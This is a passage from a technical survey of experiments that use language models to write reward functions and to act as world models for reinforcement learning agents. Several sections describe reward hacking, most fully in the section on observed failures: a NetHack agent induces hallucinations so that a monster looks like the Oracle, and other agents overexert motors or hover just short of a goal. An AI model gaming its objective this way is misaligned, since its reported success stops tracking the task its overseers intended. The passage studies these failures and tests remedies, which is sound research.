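A reward program that scores well in simulation can be useless outside it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DrEureka* with a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The policy from plain Eureka didn't walk at all. In a simulator, a policy can score well by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favor rewards without safety terms.

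DrEureka adds an instruction to the prompt asking for reward terms that encourage safe, smooth and stable movement. It also uses GPT-4 to set up domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction and motor strength during training so that the policy doesn't depend on their exact values. To find sensible ranges, DrEureka changes one property at a time and checks whether the first policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary and narrows the ranges.

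| Design | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | 0.00 |
| Reward with the safety instruction, no randomization | 1.21 |
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 randomization settings | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of the 16 | 1.83 |
| DrEureka without the tested ranges | 0.09 |

The safety instruction accounts for the increase from 0 to 1.21, since neither design used randomization. The reward alone still performed slightly worse than the human design. Without the tested ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved so dangerously that Ma and colleagues counted them as zero. GPT-4 therefore needed measurements from the simulator in addition to its general knowledge of physics.

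The average is a better guide than the best result, because finding the best policy required trying all 16 on the robot. The same applies to the test in which a robot hand turned a cube. DrEureka's best policy rotated the cube by 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the human design. On average, its policies rotated the cube by 4.7 radians and dropped it after 16 seconds.

Ma and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human-written reward. The robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a strap limited its movement, and for more than four minutes in an outdoor test.

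### Text2Reward: feedback from a person

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitness function with feedback from a person. An expert first describes the environment as a short set of Python classes, and GPT-4 writes a reward program from this description and a one-sentence goal. The system runs the program to catch errors, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero, and then trains a single policy. A person can watch the result and comment in plain language, and GPT-4 revises the program.

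On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as or better than expert ones, without human comments. For six new movements, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. No expert rewards existed for these movements, so Xie and colleagues judged success from videos.

Xie and colleagues tested the comments on a harder task, stacking one cube on another. When the prompt included an expert reward for a similar task, two rounds of feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100%. Without that example, the improvement was much smaller, so feedback worked best on a program that was already nearly right. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves as an ordinary user would, but they knew far more than such a user about what can go wrong.

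### Motif: preferences in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monster. It displays a text message on 10% to 20% of screens, which gives a language model something to compare. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, judge which of two messages was better, or whether neither was. The messages came from recordings of another agent at different stages of its training. A small network then learned a reward r from the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula.

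The agent receives r(m)/N(m)^β for a message m if r(m) is above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold removes some of the noise from mistaken preferences, and the count reduces the reward for repetition. In the earlier loop of picking up and dropping a key, for instance, dividing by N(m) with β = 1 would reduce the total reward for 50 pickups from 50 times the first bonus to 4.5 times.

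An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both rewards scored higher still. The agent trained on the score hurried down to dangerous levels, while the one trained on the language model's preferences fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. The language model also preferred messages such as "The door opens", which often come before progress. The agent therefore got its reward soon after a useful action, which made credit assignment easier.

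Changing one sentence in the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. Compared with a prompt with no information about the game, a preference for gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, a preference for combat led to 150% more kills, and a preference for descending led to 17% more descents. These experiments tested one reward form in one game. A later study led by Klissarov compared several forms on the same tasks.

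### LEARN-Opt: a search without a given success measure

LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, keeps Eureka's search but has the language model write the success measure as well as the reward functions. Its input is a plain-language description of the task and the system to be controlled. LEARN-Opt prompts the model first for a way to measure success in the recorded behaviour, then for code that uses this measure to rank the candidate reward functions. It generates three of these ranking programs and chooses the best candidate in each round by their vote.

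Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter, running with four legs, running with two, and opening a cabinet. Both systems used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, and generated eight candidate rewards per round for five rounds. The researchers ran each complete search ten times and retrained the final rewards with several random seeds.

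On average, both systems produced worse rewards than the simulator's defaults on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on the pole, the four-legged runner and the cabinet, where Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka was slightly ahead on the other two tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. Eureka's original results relied on a stronger model and twice as many candidates per round, so these results don't contradict them. They also show how much the result of a single search can vary.

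LEARN-Opt searches for rewards without a hand-made metric, but in this evaluation Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten rewards with metrics they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. A user without such a metric would need another way to choose, and the reward from a single run would probably be worse than the default reward.

### Progress as a potential

Two recent methods use a language model to estimate the agent's progress, then reward the change in that estimate. This is potential-based shaping, with the estimated progress as the potential Φ.

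Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use a single call to GPT-4o per task. The model lists the subtasks and writes two functions, one that identifies the current subtask from the state and one that computes overall progress Φ(s). The reward for each step is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if s′ meets the success test

The policy also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name, such as "grasp object". Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with five random seeds each. It beat Text2Reward and the subgoal method ELLM on nearly all of them. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the new method nearly always succeeded, while the others succeeded less than 15% of the time. The comparison did not include Eureka or any other method that searches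 over many programs.

When Zhang and colleagues used Φ as the reward for each step, success rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. One of their sample programs suggests why. Its output rises from 0 to almost 3 as the arm reaches, lifts and carries the object, then drops to 1 when the object reaches the goal. An agent that receives this number as its reward at every step earns the most by holding the object just short of the goal.

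The same program also measures progress towards the object incorrectly. It compares the current distance with the initial one, but calculates both from the hand's current position. Until the object moves, this part of the progress stays at zero however close the hand gets.

With the potential-based form, holding the object at Φ = 2.8 gives a reward of 0.99 × 2.8 − 2.8 = −0.028 per step, so the agent no longer gains by hovering. The paper's theorem omits the condition that Φ must be zero where an episode ends. This probably matters little for an agent that hovers until the time limit, because after 500 steps with γ = 0.99 the leftover term is less than 1% of the final potential.

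*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language model agents in text environments. Despite its name, the model estimates progress and doesn't predict next states. For each task, a language model uses one successful demonstration to generate a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. In one example, seeing the cup is worth 0.10, holding it 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. A frozen model then matches each new situation to a milestone. Picking up the cup gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.10, or about 0.15, and putting it down again gives a penalty of about the same size.

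Seven off-the-shelf models identified the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average. They matched a situation to the right milestone 74.7% of the time, while guessing would succeed less than 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B, the model that supplied rewards for training, chose the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

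Even with these imperfect judgments, the progress rewards beat GRPO rewarded only for the final outcome in all six of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, which covered three policies in each environment. The gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and averaged 5.1. The largest was in ScienceWorld, where success rose from 66.4% to 74.7%. However, the GRPO baseline did not use the expert demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from the information in them.

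The method also loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It computes the potential differences with γ = 0.99 but discounts future rewards by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 per step, so that earlier progress counts for more. Because the two discounts differ, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. With a discount of 0.99 for both, an agent that can see the cup and picks it up and puts it down forever gets the same shaping return as one that stands still, −0.10. With the lower discount on future rewards, looping returns about 0.05 and standing still returns about −0.02. The gain from looping is small compared with the gain from finishing the task, but it shows that the guarantee depends on using the same discount in both places.

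| System | What the language model supplies | Source of the success measure | Progress as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward program | Hand-made fitness function | No |
| DrEureka | Reward program and randomization ranges | Hand-made fitness function and success test | No |
| Text2Reward | Reward program | None required; a person can comment on videos | No |
| Motif | Preferences | None required; environment reward optional | No |
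| LEARN-Opt | Reward program and success measure | Language model during the search | No |
| Progress Reward Model | Progress program | Environment's success test | Yes |
| World Potential Model | Milestones and progress judgments | Final outcome, plus one demonstration per task | Yes, without the usual guarantee |

### Observed failures and their remedies

The most elaborate case of reward hacking in these experiments comes from Motif. In one NetHack task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the preference reward added to these points, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

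The agent had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent avoided attacking the next monster it met and waited until that monster looked like the Oracle, at which point the environment recorded a success.

The fault was in the environment's own success test, not in the language model's preference reward. An agent trained on the environment's reward alone never found the trick, because it depends on surviving for thousands of turns. The agent learned to survive from the preference reward, and using that skill for the trick earned it the 50 points. Checking the two rewards separately would not have revealed the problem.

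Klissarov and colleagues tested a remedy that counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. The agent still performed well on the corrected task, though with a lower success rate. This remedy closes one loophole after someone has noticed it. The remedies for two other exploits are more general, and their developers tested both. DrEureka's safety instruction is meant to prevent overexerted motors, and the potential-based form of the reward is meant to stop the agent from collecting reward for progress without finishing the task.

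The false Oracle is also an example of a false positive, a state mistaken for success. Scores based on images can produce false positives too. A gripper just above a cube can look much like a gripper holding it, so an image encoder may place both close to the text "the robot is holding the cube". Even a low rate of such errors matters, because training moves the agent towards the states where they occur.

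Shen and colleagues argue that a fixed representation of the goal can create an illusion of progress, so StateFactory updates its description of the goal as the situation changes. They tested StateFactory only on text, so it is unknown whether it would help with images. They also tested a critic from a vision-language world model. Its error was 0.738, above the 0.707 expected from scores unrelated to the true reward, so its scores tended to fall when the true reward rose.

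Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent no longer used hallucinations and went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same change made no significant difference when the task was to maximize the game score. The new wording shifted some preferences and therefore the reward, and training amplified the difference. Klissarov and colleagues recommend further study but did not test a remedy. Cardenoso and Caarls reduced the effect of chance in the model's output by running the whole search several times, but they did not vary the wording of the task.

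Finally, a reward can't depend on something its input leaves out. Motif's reward network takes only the game's messages as input, so events without a message get no reward. Xie and colleagues found a similar limit in an earlier method, L2R, which fills in a fixed template of reward terms. L2R could not handle objects such as chairs because its template described each object by a single point, while the simulator represents a chair's shape as a cloud of points. When they let GPT-4 write free-form code that could use all the points, it solved this problem on the same tasks.

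Running a reward program reveals when it uses a variable that doesn't exist, but not when it ignores a relevant one. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ROS, a system that selects the relevant state variables before the language model writes the reward, but they did not include it in their experiments. Ma and colleagues' results with Eureka suggest another remedy, which is to start the search from a human-written reward function. When they did this, the final reward was better than both the human one and the one Eureka produced without it on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

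## Experiments with the language model as world model

Eureka depended on a simulator fast enough for hundreds of training runs, and many problems have no such simulator. For example, an agent may not be able to undo a purchase on a shopping site, and a physical robot can't practise faster than real time. A language model that predicts the result of each action could serve as the simulator.

Researchers use these predictions in three ways. An agent can simulate a few candidate actions before it takes one. A developer can train a policy on whole simulated episodes, and the policy then runs without the world model. The language model can also write a code world model for a conventional planner to search.

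### RAP: looking ahead with tree search

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, an early system for looking ahead. One language model proposes actions, predicts the next states and helps to score them, with a different prompt for each job. The main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks.

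RAP plans with MCTS. It builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action, and it repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the current state and follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree. At each state s it takes the action a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q estimates the future reward, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts visits to the state that the action leads to, and w is a weight.
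2. **Expansion.** The system adds the possible actions from that state, and the language model predicts where each one leads.
3. **Simulation.** From a new state, the system repeatedly takes the action with the highest immediate reward and predicts its result, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. **Back-propagation.** The system uses the rewards along this path to update Q for every action on it.

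The second term in the selection rule is a bonus for rarely tried actions, like the one in UCB. Suppose the search has visited a state ten times, taking an action with Q = 0.6 eight times and an action with Q = 0.4 twice. With w = 1, their scores are 1.14 and 1.47, so the search takes the second action next.

In Blocksworld, the language model predicts only what an action changes, and the system updates the list of facts about the blocks. The reward combines the log-probability that the language model gives to the action with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. The rules of the puzzle determine the legal actions, so the language model only has to rank them.

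Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, a model with 33 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the length of the shortest solution. In the direct methods, the language model writes out a whole plan after seeing four examples.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, direct | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, direct, best of ten plans | 23 | 7 | 0 |
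| GPT-4, direct | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

Across all 201 problems, RAP with 20 iterations solved 64% and GPT-4 solved 48%. Nearly all of this lead came from the shorter problems. RAP was also given the legal moves, whereas the direct methods could produce illegal plans. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the rules, the search and the world model.

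Longer plans remained hard. With the larger Llama-2 70B and a fuller set of problems, RAP solved 67% of the two-step problems but only 9% of the twelve-step ones. Success on twelve-step problems rose to 32% when the example solutions in the prompt were as long as the solution to the test problem.

RAP's advantage was also small on school mathematics, which involves little to simulate. An action in this task is a sub-question, and the next state is its answer. RAP solved 48.6% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten direct answers.

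The search is expensive too. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), which reduces the cost of tree search, uses only ten Blocksworld problems in its test with RAP because of the price of the model calls.

Web agents usually look fewer steps ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, reports that the web-task planner WebDreamer performed worse as its simulations became longer. R-WoM, which adds tutorial passages to the prompt, remained useful for up to three steps on a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

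### WorldCoder: writing the model as a program

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, has the language model write a program instead of making individual predictions. The agent acts in the environment and records each transition (s, a, s′). The language model writes Python functions that predict transitions and rewards, and the system checks them against the recorded data. When a prediction is wrong, the language model repairs the program. A planner then uses the program to search for a good plan, and the agent's next actions supply new data.

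In the key-and-door grid, a first draft might contain this function:

```python
def toggle(s):
    if s.ahead == "door":
        return s.replace(door="open")
    return s
```

If the agent has only ever used toggle while holding the key, this function fits all the data. The planner finds the seven-step plan that skips the key, but the real door stays locked. The program mispredicted this new transition, so the language model adds the condition `s.holding == "key"`. Planning with the program tends to expose errors that make a plan look too good. Errors that make a plan look too bad are harder to find. If the program predicts that doors never open, the planner is unlikely to choose a plan that involves opening one.

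Plaat and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a finished program makes no calls to the language model. The 400 predictions in the earlier planning example therefore become 400 runs of a short function. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder also learns from relatively few environment steps and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to write the world model as a program. The language model proposes edits, and the search keeps the versions that best predict a fixed set of recorded transitions. Because the data is fixed, the agent can't collect missing cases, such as one in which it toggles a door without a key.

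Writing the program can be the most computationally demanding step. Zhang and colleagues note that agents use substantial computation to repeatedly write, repair and query these simulators. The program must also represent what the agent can't see. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions one approach for partially observable problems, in which a language model guides the writing of probabilistic programs.

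Later systems turn a game's written rules into a full simulator, and searching that simulator often works at least as well as having a language model play directly.

(The name "code world model" has a second meaning. Meta's model CWM, with 32 billion parameters, is a language model trained on records of running programs. It predicts what code will do, rather than being a program that predicts what an environment will do.)

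### Three tests of a prompted world model

The simplest test of a world model compares its predicted next state with the real one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, argue that this test can be misleading because a model with more accurate predictions can still choose worse actions. Suppose two actions are worth 80 and 100. A model that predicts 95 and 90 is much more accurate than one that predicts 150 and 200, but only the less accurate model picks the better action.

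They therefore tested decisions as well as predictions, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 31 text environments with tasks ranging from washing clothes to forging a key. For each environment, they wrote a program that reliably solves the task, which gave them correct action sequences to test against.

In policy verification, the world model receives one of these sequences and simulates the last quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. It then predicts the final score, whether the game is over and whether the agent has won. Accuracy fell as the simulated part grew, but the longest tasks weren't always the hardest. The models did well on some long tasks for which they had the necessary background knowledge.

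Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only action sequences that work. A model that predicted success for every plan would get that part of the test right every time. This gap is serious because a planner tends to find plans that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

In action proposal, the model lists between one and ten promising actions out of roughly 800. A list counts as correct if it contains the next action in the known solution. With ten proposals, GPT-4o's lists were correct most of the time in most tasks. However, its accuracy was very low on a few key steps, and a task's difficulty depended more on these steps than on its length.

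Policy planning combines the two abilities: the model chooses each action and predicts its result, and the researchers then run the finished plan in the real environment. Success fell as the model had to plan more of the task itself. The results were also less stable than in the separate tests, and the gap between the two models was less clear. Some failures were formatting errors. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the separate tests are still useful for locating a failure.

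### *From Word to World*: accuracy over long rollouts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments in *From Word to World*, comparing prompted models with two small models fine-tuned on recorded episodes. GPT-4o generated 40,000 to 70,000 episodes in each of four environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). A fifth environment, StableToolBench, had 160,000 single-turn examples in which the models had to predict the output of software tools.

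The first three numeric columns in the table give the percentage of next states predicted exactly. The last column measures whole episodes, as explained below.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
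| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | Not tested |

Fine-tuning helped in every environment, but part of the gain probably comes from learning the environment's wording, because a prediction counts as wrong if it describes the right state in different words. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. A world model without this hidden information would do worse.

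To test long rollouts, Li and colleagues let an agent complete a task inside the world model and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. On WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of real episodes and 16.5% of replays, a ratio of 0.56. The ratio compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the agent succeeded on the same tasks both times.

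The world model misjudged both failures and successes. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated episode but only 69% of replays, so the world model counted some failures as successes. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of simulated episodes and 58% of replays, so the world model sometimes failed to recognise a success. False successes are worse for training because they reward a policy for failing.

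WebShop was difficult largely because the world model had to generate search results itself. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depended on the agent. GPT-4o-mini's ratio on WebShop was only 0.16, probably because a weak agent reaches states that GPT-4o's episodes rarely contain. In ScienceWorld, replacing 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with 1,000 from each of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not among the four. Data from strong agents alone is therefore a poor basis for simulating weak ones, which is a problem for reinforcement learning because the policy usually starts out weak.

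### Why one-step accuracy doesn't guarantee a good plan

Suppose a world model predicts 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that a 50-step rollout contains no error is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Raising this to 90% would take an accuracy of 99.8% per step. (The simulation lemma bounds how much return such errors can cost in the worst case.)

Real errors aren't independent, which can make rollouts fail more often than they would if errors were independent. For example, a model might predict 49 of 50 steps correctly but always get the locked door wrong, so it has 98% accuracy and never produces a correct rollout. The key steps that Yang and colleagues found are of this kind.

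However, many errors are harmless. With WebShop's per-step accuracy of 79%, about 10% of ten-step rollouts would be free of mistakes if errors were independent. Yet the replays succeeded two thirds as often as the agents did in the real shop. A wrong product description, for example, doesn't affect the outcome if the agent was never going to buy that product.

A world model's prediction should lead to the same decision as the true state. The survey by Li and colleagues describes BehR, a training method that uses this as its reward. BehR takes the action the agent actually chose next and checks how likely a reference policy is to choose it after seeing the predicted state instead of the true one. A predicted shop page that leaves out only the product the agent wants scores badly, even though it can be almost identical to the real page.

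### Checking an action before taking it

A world model can be useful even if it can't support long plans. In WebShop, checking out ends the episode, so the agent can't undo a wrong purchase. In one test in *From Word to World*, the agent simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping.

Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of checks from two to 50. Every agent improved, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with a limit of two checks, but reached only 25.6% with a limit of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 61% to 65% with a limit of four, but reached only 62% with a limit of 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and make its behaviour less like the data the world model learned from.

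An agent also has to use its world model. The survey by Li and colleagues cites work in which some agents used one in fewer than 1% of episodes.

### DreamGym: training on simulated experience

Looking ahead requires extra computation at every decision. Training on simulated experience moves this computation to before the agent is used. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way with a system called DreamGym.

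DreamGym's world model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It receives the task, the history, the agent's action and a few similar transitions from a store of past experience. It reasons about the action's consequences in words, then outputs the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The states are simplified descriptions. For example, in an online shop, the model lists the items on a page and leaves out the HTML.

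The same model generates new tasks by varying existing ones. It selects tasks on which the current policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, measured by the variance of the rewards. With eight attempts, four successes give a variance of 0.25 and one success gives 0.11. If all eight attempts have the same result, the variance is zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the task under GRPO.

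Chen and colleagues trained three language models with three to eight billion parameters and tested them in the real environments. The table gives their average success rates in percent. WebArena-Lite consists of tasks on realistic websites.

| Training | Real transitions for the policy | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded episodes | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
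| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

On WebShop, training in simulation worked about as well as training on 80,000 real transitions, but on ALFWorld it was worse than real training and no better than imitation. On both, training in simulation and then briefly in the real environment gave the best result, which suggests that the agent learns most of the task in simulation and that real experience corrects the simulation's errors.

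The zero in the table refers only to the policy, which used no real transitions. The world model learned from recorded ones, but it didn't need many. With 10,000 samples, policies already exceeded 50% on WebShop.

The relative gain was largest on WebArena-Lite, though success remained rare. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% there, but its results table gives 9% to 15%. Training on the real websites did badly partly because they cannot be reliably reset after each attempt, whereas a simulation can.

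Removing the reasoning step lowered success from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. Removing the generated tasks had a similar effect. Policies trained on one web environment did fairly well on the other but much worse on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Later simulated environments

The survey by Li and colleagues compares several later systems that follow the same approach. In Simia-RL, one language model simulates the environment and calculates the reward. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained in the real environment. Li and colleagues attribute this to more consistent feedback from the simulation. This is plausible, but a simulation that is easier to learn from isn't necessarily more accurate.

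The main difficulty is that as a policy learns, it reaches states the world model has never seen, where the model's predictions become less and less accurate. DynaWeb therefore updates the world model and the policy together and mixes a small share of real expert episodes into the training. WebEvolver alternates between the policy and the world model, fine-tuning both on successful episodes and then using the improved world model to generate more episodes.

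Another solution is to store the state outside the language model. AWM generates more than 1,000 environments, each backed by a database. When the agent calls a tool, the system queries the database, so an order the agent has cancelled stays cancelled. Training in these environments improved agents on a tool-use benchmark and on tasks unlike those in training. However, the approach is less flexible and suits bookings and orders better than open-ended web pages.

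A model can also learn by imitating simulated episodes. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 successful episodes from the world model. On ScienceWorld, it did as well as a model trained on 1,000 real episodes, and training on both sets gave the best result.

### Learning to predict as practice for acting

In the systems described so far, the world model is separate from the policy or at least has its own prompt. Two methods from 2026 train the policy itself to predict next states, in the hope that it will act better. Neither uses the predictions when the agent acts.

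The first, RWML, comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, published in February. The language model acts in the environment to collect transitions. Then, given the history and an action from one of these transitions, it reasons about the result and writes a predicted next state. A separate embedding model turns the predicted and real states into vectors. The reward is 1 if the cosine distance between the vectors is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the language model is trained on this reward with GRPO. Most of the easy examples are left out of this training. Ordinary training on task success follows.

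The researchers compared this with supervised training on the same data, in which the model learns to reproduce the exact text of the next state. They used ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with tools. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised next-state prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
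| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML more than doubled success on ALFWorld without any information about whether the agent had completed a task, though training with task reward was still far more effective. On τ²-Bench the two methods performed about equally, and combining them worked best in both environments. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, adding RWML to task reward raised success from 79.2% to 90.1%.

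Supervised prediction on its own made the agent worse. The exact wording of a web page or tool output is mostly irrelevant to the next decision, and learning to copy it can damage other abilities. But the supervised version also predicted without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised training.

TAPO suggests that supervised prediction can help if it happens alongside the task training. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces the necessary data. Each episode contains the observation that followed each action, and methods such as GRPO make no direct use of it as something to predict. At regular intervals, TAPO adds an update that minimizes

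L(θ) = −E[ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

where θ stands for the weights that the policy and the predictions share. This takes some extra computation but no extra environment steps. Failed episodes are as useful as successful ones, since the environment's response is real in both.

Li, Peng and colleagues tested TAPO on WebShop and ALFWorld with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Adding it to GRPO raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on WebShop with the smaller model, from 56.8% to 66.2%. Adding it to GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, raised the success rate by an average of 2.9 points, and some of these gains are within the variation between runs. The gains may be smaller because predicting observations and assigning credit to individual steps both partly make up for the lack of feedback during an episode.

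The idea for TAPO came partly from the theory that a generally capable agent's policy must contain a world model. The theory doesn't imply the reverse, that learning to predict makes an agent capable. The experiments are better evidence for that claim, but they cover only a few environments.

### Prompted, trained and code-based models

The survey by Li and colleagues sorts text world models by how developers build them. The table summarizes the survey's comparison and includes figures from the experiments the survey covers.

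| | Prompted | Trained | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Limited by what the language model already knows; declines within a few steps | Nearly exact in closed text environments; lower in open ones; unreliable outside its training data | Exact and repeatable if the program has the right rules |
| Cost to build | Very low | About 20,000 episodes for a closed environment; over a million for the open web | Writing and repairing a program for each environment |
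| Cost to run | A language model call per prediction | A call per prediction, often to a smaller model | Almost nothing |
| Ways to check it | Compare samples with real transitions | Compare samples and replay whole episodes | Also read the code and test individual rules |

The survey recommends writing the world model as code when the rules are fixed and a programmer could specify them, as with games and many software tools. For everyday situations or unfamiliar websites, it recommends a trained model if enough data is available and a prompted one if not.

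The gap between prompted and trained models is one of the survey's firmest conclusions, but it rests largely on *From Word to World*, which has the same first author as the survey. Much of that evidence comes from scoring predictions on their exact wording. The consistency ratios are better support for trained models, though Li and colleagues reported them only for the fine-tuned ones.

A program that can be checked may still be wrong. If it lets a door open without a key, it will make that mistake every time, and a test will find the mistake only if someone thinks to try that. The available checks also differ between fields. One system inspects a database before and after each action, while another checks whether a program exits normally. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, found that researchers have good methods for testing whether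 a generated environment works correctly but have done much less to measure how closely it resembles the real one.

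## Experiments that compare the roles on the same tasks

A few studies have tried two or more roles on the same tasks. None changed only the role, so the other differences between the methods matter as much as the scores.

### Choosing actions or supplying rewards

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues compared a language model that chooses actions with language models that supply rewards. They used five hard tasks on simple web pages (MiniWob), the word-guessing game Wordle, NetHack, and three robot-arm tasks from the simulator MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer.

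The direct policy was GPT-4o. Its prompt contained example solutions, and the model reasoned step by step and criticized its own plan before acting. It had to use the environment's basic actions, without pretrained skills like SayCan's. The rewards came from two smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A conventional reinforcement learning agent then trained on these rewards instead of the environment's own.

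Of the four forms of reward described earlier, only preferences, converted to rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula, worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. Reward programs depended heavily on extra information. With only camera images to work from, GPT-4o's programs led to 0% success without an expert demonstration and 79% with one.

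Agents trained on preferences matched GPT-4o on the web tasks and beat it clearly in the other three domains. They also did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, with an average score of 89.9 against 86.3. (The MetaWorld part of that average comes from a fine-tuned reward model.)

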